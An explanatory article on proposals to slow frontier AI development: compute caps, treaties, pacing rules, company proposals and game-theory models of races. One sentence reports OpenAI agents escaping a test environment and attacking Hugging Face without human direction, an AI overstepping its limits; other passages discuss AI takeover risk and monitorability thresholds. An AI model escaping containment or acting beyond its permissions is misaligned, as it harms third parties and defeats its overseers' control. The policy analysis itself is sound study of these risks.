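# Can AI development be slowed? Funding limits, protection from misuse, and military demand for robots

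## What it would mean to slow AI, and what can be limited

Slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) means using law, money or agreement among companies to hold back the growth in what AI systems can do. The debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A company trains such a model by feeding a neural network enormous amounts of text, code and worked problems, while a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers improve. This takes data centres full of specialised chips. The chips, data centres and electricity are together called compute.

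In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the AI industry to improve its best models more slowly. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). People can easily agree with "slowing AI" in general because the phrase covers at least four different aims.

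### Four aims

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Martin says the hope is to slow it just enough for safety measures to catch up. A pause temporarily stops training or research that would make AI more capable. Martin thinks the industry prefers pacing out of a kind of fatalism, since an indefinite stop looks impractical if somebody will build the technology sooner or later.

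When a company delays release, it continues its research but keeps a finished model from its customers for a while. Restricting use limits what people may do with a model, for instance by having it refuse questions about nerve agents, without limiting research or release. Most existing rules restrict use. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) criticize governments for concentrating on use and deployment while leaving large training runs mostly unregulated. They want a pause, and one of them works for the campaign group PauseAI, but one can accept the distinction without supporting a pause.

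A law that forbade companies to sell a new frontier model until outsiders had tested it for six months would delay release, but it probably would not slow progress in capabilities. Anthropic provides a real example. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express reports that the recent speed-up came from models Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That figure is based on informal polls and interviews and probably overstates the gain. Still, an unreleased model was already helping to build its successors, and a six-month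 wait before sale would not stop that work. The wait might slow research indirectly by delaying the revenue that funds the next model. It would not limit what customers did with the model after its release.

### What goes into a frontier model

Slowing AI capabilities, rather than the release or use of models, requires acting on what goes into making a model. The inputs usually listed are chips, electricity, money, researchers, data and algorithms. They differ greatly in who controls them and how much of them an outsider can see.

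Chips are the easiest to count. A handful of companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the advanced ones, and even fewer can manufacture them. A government can therefore act at the factory, at export or at the data centre that buys the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their scheme on these bottlenecks, with a registry to track each chip from maker to user. It is much harder to see what a buyer runs on them, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one.

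Regulators measure the compute that goes into a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposals often cite thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips. A cluster of that speed, running at full capacity, would reach the training threshold in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Limits on cluster size and limits on training runs are therefore not interchangeable.

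Utilities and grid operators supply a data centre's electricity, and local authorities decide whether it can be built. A large site needs substations and cooling equipment, which appear in planning files and satellite images. These records show how much computing the site could do but little about its purpose.

Boards, shareholders and lenders control the money for AI development. Listed companies publish their capital spending every quarter, so total spending is fairly visible. Companies usually don't disclose how they split it between training new models and serving existing ones.

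Researchers answer to their employers but can leave, and governments decide which foreign researchers get visas. Outsiders can estimate how many people a company employs, but they mostly learn what those people work on when the company volunteers the information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a rare example, reports that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment (roughly, making models do what their makers intend) rose by 77% from January to September. Outsiders know less about data. Developers collect it from the public web, buy it, or generate it with their own models, and they treat the details as a trade secret.

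Algorithms, the methods by which a company turns compute and data into a capable model, are the least visible input because they sit in code and in people's heads. Even an invited inspector may be unable to describe them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts by saying that publication risked handing others "a road map" to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He may well be right, but the public must then take METR's word, and METR had access only because the company granted it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) likewise says that outside evaluators in general depend on company policy for access.

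Better algorithms also gradually weaken any fixed compute cap, meaning a legal limit on the compute that may go into one training run or into a company's research. Suppose that improved methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every year. After three years, a developer that obeys the cap can train a model that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. To address this, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the cap, using capability tests to decide how far to lower it.

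OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested tracking the results of AI development instead of the inputs. He proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores meaning better predictions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likes the idea but points out that it covers only pretraining, the initial phase of learning from text, and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. OpenAI's models barely improved on this measure in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training plainly made them more useful.

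AI itself has lately become an input to AI development. OpenAI now counts coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, alongside data, labour and compute. It asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are stated preferences, and the researchers didn't have to give anything up. But they suggest that a laboratory short of one input can make up part of the loss with another, which would make limiting a single input less effective.

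### Dual use, misuse and machines that act alone

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Software that recognises vehicles in a video can count traffic or find tanks. Misuse is a narrower term for using a model to do harm, usually against its maker's rules or the law. Martin cites an Anthropic report on users who tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. Companies respond with misuse safeguards, such as refusals, identity checks, and restricted access. These safeguards are much weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters are published, because anyone can run and alter such models.

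Two kinds of problems are often confused with misuse. An army that uses a model lawfully, under contract, is not misusing it in this sense, whatever one thinks of the war. The other kind occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any person telling them to. Checking users' identities would not have helped prevent the attack.

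The terms "drone" and "killer robot" cover military machines that differ widely in how much they do on their own. A person steers a remotely operated machine by radio, picks the target and decides whether to fire. Some machines do part of this work alone. For example, a drone may hold its course when jamming cuts the radio link, or keep its camera on a truck the operator has chosen. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. Such a weapon does not need AI, since simple fixed rules are enough to attack anything that emits a particular radar signal.

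These differences are hard to see from outside. A drone that tracks a marked truck and one that chooses a truck itself may have the same body, camera and chip, and differ only in their software and orders. According to Anews, public information does not always establish how much a human took part in a given attack.

The software on such a drone is also much smaller and more specialised than a frontier model. A frontier model runs on racks of chips in a data centre and handles almost any subject, while an on-board model has to run on a small, battery-powered chip and may only find vehicles in a picture. For example, an image-recognition network might need 10 billion operations to process one picture, and about three times that to learn from it. Training it on a million pictures, a hundred times each, would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one three-millionth of the 10²⁵ threshold. A strict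 cap on frontier training could therefore not affect the drone's software at all, and a ban on autonomous weapons need not slow any frontier laboratory. The two technologies do overlap in some ways, since a frontier model can help an engineer write the drone's code, and armed forces also want large models for work behind the front.

### The present pace and the money behind it

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot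 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. Over a year, the horizon would grow eightfold at the four-month rate and about seventeenfold at the 89-day rate.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks where a computer can check the answer, but judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

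Scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included.

How much a limit could slow AI depends on what is causing the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead find that spending and other inputs explain much of it. If METR is right, a compute cap would still slow progress, because compute has kept growing, but it would leave much of the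 acceleration untouched. If the economists are right, limits on money and hardware would have a larger effect.

Naam's main complaint is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI agents can do. He calculates that on real work inside AI companies, agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. That gap is serious, though the 80% threshold makes the tasks look short. Agents can complete longer tasks less reliably, and they are improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

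Spending is easier to measure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, confirms two of these plans, about $220 billion for Amazon and $170 billion for Microsoft. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) rounds the technology giants' total up to $750 billion. Not all of this money goes to AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

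Investors have begun to object. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell by 70% in a year, and they are borrowing and selling shares to keep building. Alphabet, Google's parent, missed its earnings forecasts, left its spending plan unchanged and lost almost 13% of its market value in a day. Yet the only cut to the four plans since July was $5 billion at Microsoft, caused by late deliveries of capacity. Fitzgerald reports early signs of larger budgets in 2027. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could by then equal 2.5% of American economic output, so a slowdown would hurt well beyond the industry.

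Almost any proposal to limit this growth meets two objections. The first is that rivals will continue, so whoever slows down gives up the lead. Martin describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both might gain from joint restraint but neither will hold back without some assurance that the other will too. The second objection is that armed forces will insist on having the technology, and governments will exempt them from any limit or refuse to sign one. According to Anews, major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, have already opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

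## The proposals: limits on training, research, money and release

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed. The letter gave no way to predict whether a half-trained model would end up more powerful than GPT-4, did not name an inspector, and set no condition for ending the pause beyond the six-month minimum.

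No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced a competitor, xAI, that July. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace AI development. By then several groups had published proposals with specific numbers.

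### A draft treaty and its inspectors

The strictest of these designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence with today's methods because it expects this to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and supervision, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

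These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would have ruled out both. The drafters were cautious because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models.

The United States and China would lead an executive council, which other powerful states could join, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. Members could use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that stayed outside or cheated, and as a last resort would disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last until researchers have solved the safety problem, which could take decades. They concede that the halt would give up useful technology and the American lead, that it could expose secrets to inspectors, and that the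 political will for it does not yet exist.

To check compliance, member states would first locate existing chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine supply records, mandatory reports, power consumption data, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Owners would then have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility.

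The number 16 is plausible given how long that many chips would take to reach the two compute thresholds. If an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. One hidden group could therefore evade the approval rule quickly but would be slow to break the outright ban. Ten hidden groups working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks, if the slow connections between them did not reduce their speed. The scheme therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips, including those that changed hands years before anyone kept a register.

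Inside a monitored facility, inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer questions). At first they would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of the monitoring, allowing more kinds of use with fewer visits. Research is harder to check because a new algorithm can't be detected by measuring power use. The agreement would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Detecting violations would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

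### Pacing the companies of one country

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which outlines several increasingly difficult measures the US government could order without waiting for a treaty. The project argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal.

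The simplest proposal is a temporary pause. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers, and any compute customers didn't use would stand idle. A milder version would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive internal access would check how each company divided its compute. Companies could not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because a friendly customer could otherwise do the research and sell them the results.

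One problem with the 25% share is that safety research and capabilities research often look alike. The project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share for capabilities research would bear the full cost but split the benefits with its rivals. However, researchers might then avoid using their best models and methods in safety experiments, for fear of giving them away. The project suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share if it advances safety without advancing capabilities too much.

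Another of its measures limits the AI that companies may use for AI research. In the simplest form, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist such research. The rule is attractive because it directly restricts AI assistance, which METR tentatively estimates explains most of the recent acceleration. It would have little effect if AI turned out to be poor at research, so sceptics would have less reason to worry about it. Companies would also tend to release new models to the public before they could use them to develop successors. Auditors would have to decide what counts as assisting research. Debugging a training program presumably would, but summarising a meeting about it might not.

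The most ambitious measure would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of control over our future, though nobody has a reliable method for measuring this. The government would forbid that chance to exceed, say, 1% a month. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the combined risk would reach about 40% after 17 months. The project itself notes that 1% a month is enormous compared with the one-in-a-billion limit per flight-hour that American regulators set for catastrophic failures in aircraft. It derives the 1% figure, as an illustration, by supposing that the risk of an AI takeover would be roughly 40% under this rule if the United States stayed ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed.

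By November, members of the project were concentrating on compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, with details such as the user, chip type and hours used. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable. Mixed jobs would count as capabilities research. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

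Larsen and Dean give an illustrative disclosure in which a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. They would cap the capabilities share, and they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI). They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the year to arrange something more durable.

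A cap on the share of compute also lets the amount grow. If the company in the example doubled its chips every year, 15% of its compute would equal the original 64% after about two years. A government that wanted a lasting limit would have to keep lowering the share or cap the amount itself.

A related design does fix the quantity, with a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for research. Below the cap, a progressive tax makes each additional block of research compute cost more than the last. A company could still run an unusually promising experiment, but it would have a reason to drop mediocre ones. The cap addresses dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a model escaping control, while the tax addresses harms that grow gradually with capabilities. A separate limit on single training runs would make evasion harder. Regulators could adjust the tax and both limits as evidence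 came in. They would need a truthful account of what each chip did, which Larsen and Dean's disclosures would supply.

Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, are less sure that pacing would do more good than harm. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety, or into spreading existing AI more widely, only if they passed such a threshold. This avoids slowing down for a danger that may never come. It also depends on someone noticing the threshold in time, so several of the recommendations would give the government more information and expertise.

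### Taxes and a ban on building

Governments could also tax AI. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists taxes that cities, states and the federal government could impose on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation. He recommends none in particular, and slowing AI is not his main purpose, though he says taxes can discourage speculative investment. A tax on computer equipment or a tariff on AI chips makes it more expensive to build up compute. A token tax, charged on the fragments of text a model processes, could instead fall mostly on use and might even make research more attractive to a company than serving customers.

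Taxes are comparatively easy to enforce because revenue agencies already exist, but they slow AI only if they make companies buy less. Alphabet kept its spending plan even when its share price plunged, which suggests that a modest tax would change little.

A blunter proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act of 2026, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress had enacted national safeguards. Compliance would be relatively easy to check, because a building site that needs its own substation is hard to hide. But the halt would leave companies free to decide how to use the chips they already have. A company short of data-centre space could serve fewer customers and keep its researchers fully supplied with chips, which is the opposite of what the AI Futures Project wants.

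Fist and colleagues cite broad bans on new data centres as an example of the poorly reasoned measures that a political backlash could produce. Congress has moved in the opposite direction. On 1 December it passed a law that makes it easier to build large projects requiring federal approval, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

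On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology promises great benefits. He wants an American law based on five principles.

Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it and again when they begin using it internally. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its sale.

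The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the period substantially. Before any extension, it would be at most a third of the nine months that the AI Futures Project had suggested.

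annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a period might work in practice. A developer regularly saves versions of a model during training. For each version it wants to use, it would send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact parameters, and the clock would start. Any later change to the parameters produces a different hash, so the company could not quietly substitute a better version after the wait. It could continue to train the model in the meantime, and in an emergency the auditor could let it use one named version early.

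Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's model. They have wide uncertainty and rest on the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

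Amodei's last principle is pacing, which the law could impose either by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities or by forbidding models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he prefers capability levels, which an agency would set. Lifland prefers the compute limit because an auditor can count chip-hours, whereas companies and regulators could argue endlessly about whether safeguards match a model's capabilities. But the AI Futures Project itself observed in August that limiting capabilities work to a constant share of compute produces most of its delay early on, while models are still relatively weak. An agency that could judge safety accurately would slow companies when it mattered most, but Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid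 contested decisions.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also backs three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, as part of his answer to the worry about China.

OpenAI's much vaguer plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and as people's abilities grow. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing. A model's perplexity, along with other evaluations, would show where it stands relative to the thresholds.

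Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI sets no number for the first limit, names no inspector, specifies no penalty, and relies on standards that laboratories agree among themselves. Outsiders can't verify the perplexity scores, because those scores come from OpenAI's internal code. Perplexity also misses what the later stages of training add, so the proposal would have to rely heavily on the other evaluations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

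### Chips that pile up during a pause

A common objection to pauses is compute overhang, the stock of chips that builds up while companies cannot train on them. When the pause ends, companies can use the whole stock at once. If a company normally triples its training compute every year, its first model after a two-year pause would use nine times the compute of the last one, with no model in between. Safety researchers would have had two more years but only the old model to study, and the public would get two years' change in one step.

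In this example, the new model is no more powerful than the one the company would have had by then without the pause. The pause still delayed progress up to that point, so the objection is more about the size of the step than the total amount of progress. Regulators can make the step smaller by raising the limit in stages, as Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

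A ban on new data centres would do more than a ban on training to stop chips from piling up. If companies could not train with new chips, they might order fewer, but perhaps not many fewer if customers were eager to rent the spare capacity. Requiring companies to use their chips to serve customers would not remove the overhang of chips, because companies could return them to training as soon as the rule ended.

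Knowledge also accumulates. The AI Futures Project admits that during its pause people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models, and that companies might stockpile training data beforehand. For similar reasons, annawang would let training continue during the waiting period. The objection is therefore strong against a complete pause that ends all at once but much weaker against a limit that rises slowly.

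### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Finke says that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models trained under it. How soon this matters depends on the level of the cap and the speed of research. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a developer that obeyed MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP limit could match DeepSeek-R1 after two years. A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today could be trained within the limit after about ten years, or about two and a half if AI researchers shortened the halving time to three months.

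A low cap therefore gains time, and regulators can gain more by lowering it further, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. But each reduction extends the rules to smaller groups of chips. Inspectors would eventually have to visit universities and ordinary businesses, and the scheme would lose the advantage of having only a few giant data centres to inspect.

MIRI's researchers would restrict research into better algorithms. Larsen and Dean would instead limit the compute available for it, because they reason that people find better algorithms largely by running experiments. This requires no list of forbidden ideas or judgment about a paper's content. Someone could still have a good idea and test it with little compute, and the limit covers only the companies that report. Still, it would slow the algorithmic progress that makes a training cap less effective, and auditors can measure how much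 compute a company uses.

### Why the end is hard to design

Anyone who signs a limit on AI will want to know when the limit ends. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit provisions mostly cover a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

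A good condition for relaxing the limits would track the danger, and everyone would be able to see when it had been met. Those two requirements conflict. A date is clear but has no connection with safety, and developers could spend the last months before it preparing to race ahead. A list of mathematical problems about provably safe AI would be nearly as clear, but researchers might solve them all without making actual models any safer. MIRI suggests waiting for an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. That condition would track the danger more closely, but it would give great power to whoever decides that a consensus exists, and companies with fortunes at stake would lobby for one answer while opponents of AI lobbied for the other.

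Governments would insist on a right to withdraw anyway. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such build so far took around four months, so he recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving, which would let them resume work before the outsider finished. Members could also withdraw for worse reasons, and countries often disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate, as they still do over North Korea's from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

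Overall, he recommends starting with a fixed period in which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development. Governments could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The plan postpones the hardest question, which is what "safe" means, but it may be the best that negotiators can do, since it would let governments begin before they agree on an answer.

### The proposals by aim

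| Proposal | Pacing | Pause | Delaying release | Restricting use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | No | Yes, for systems beyond GPT-4 | No | No |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Supervises mid-sized training runs | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| AI Futures Project: all compute to customers | No | Yes, as a stopgap | No | No |
| AI Futures Project: compute shares or nine-month rule | Yes | No | No | Only the use of AI in AI research |
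| AI Futures Project: risk ceiling | Yes | If the risk is too high | Possibly | Possibly, inside companies |
| 15% cap by Larsen and Dean | Yes | No | No | No |
| Research cap with progressive tax | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thresholds by Fist and colleagues | Only after a threshold | No | No | No |
| Taxes listed by Ramzanali | Indirectly | No | No | Some make use more expensive |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Indirectly | Of construction, not training | No | No |
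| Principles of Amodei | Yes | For models the government blocks | Yes, through tests and blocking powers | Mainly the use of new models in AI research |
| Limits proposed by OpenAI | Yes | At a threshold, until safeguards suffice | Not specified | Not specified |

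## Models of a race: when restraint holds and when it fails

A country that adopts any of these limits has to consider what its rivals will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain when rivals would keep to a limit and when they would race.

In the simplest version, a leading country and a following one each decide whether to restrain their AI development or advance. The economist Li Gan has put numbers on this choice. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the two countries these payoffs, with the leader's first:

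| | Follower restrains itself | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader restrains itself | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint (2.5 each) to a race (1.0 each). But if the follower holds back, the leader gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by holding back too. If the follower advances, the leader gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by holding back. The leader does better by advancing in either case, and the follower faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Martin sees among the AI companies.

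Gan derives the payoffs from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control over AI is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one gets ahead alone. A catastrophe destroys all of this. Its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 90% of 3 (1 for survival plus 2 for its share of control), minus 0.2, which is 2.5.

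Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that the real situation is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing makes catastrophes more likely, that people overestimate its rewards, and that it encourages opponents to race too. Gan's formulas give a different result if the danger is greater. If the chance of catastrophe when one country advances alone were 35% instead of 20%, a lone advance would be worth 2.45, slightly less than mutual restraint. A country that trusted its rival to hold back would then have no reason to cheat, though it would still race if it expected the rival to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn the United States against provoking it.

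### Detection and decisive leads

Suppose the dilemma is real and the two countries agree to stop. Each can still advance in secret, hoping for a payoff of 3.2. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own program and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. A cheater that is caught with probability q can expect 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q. This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when q is about 32%, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would miss most of it.

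The required probability of detection depends on how much a lead is worth. If an undetected advance were worth 6 instead of 3.2, inspectors would have to catch 70% of cheaters. If it were worth 2.5 or less, nobody would need inspectors. A lead is worth most when the country ahead can turn it into lasting control before the other can respond.

Timing matters too, because detecting a breach is useless once the cheater has won. The response window is the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. If the window is long, slow or occasional inspections may still catch the breach in time.

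### How races erode safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) also models a race without any agreement, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

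A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, lowering its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s times e, where s is the team's safety level and e is the level of enmity. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, because differences in ability then affect who wins more than lowering safety does.

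Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
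| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest takes risks whenever the second is close behind, and a team that took risks then wins. When teams are less hostile to each other, however, knowing every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

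In this model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In its model, a number m, called decisiveness, determines how reliably the better performer wins. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50.

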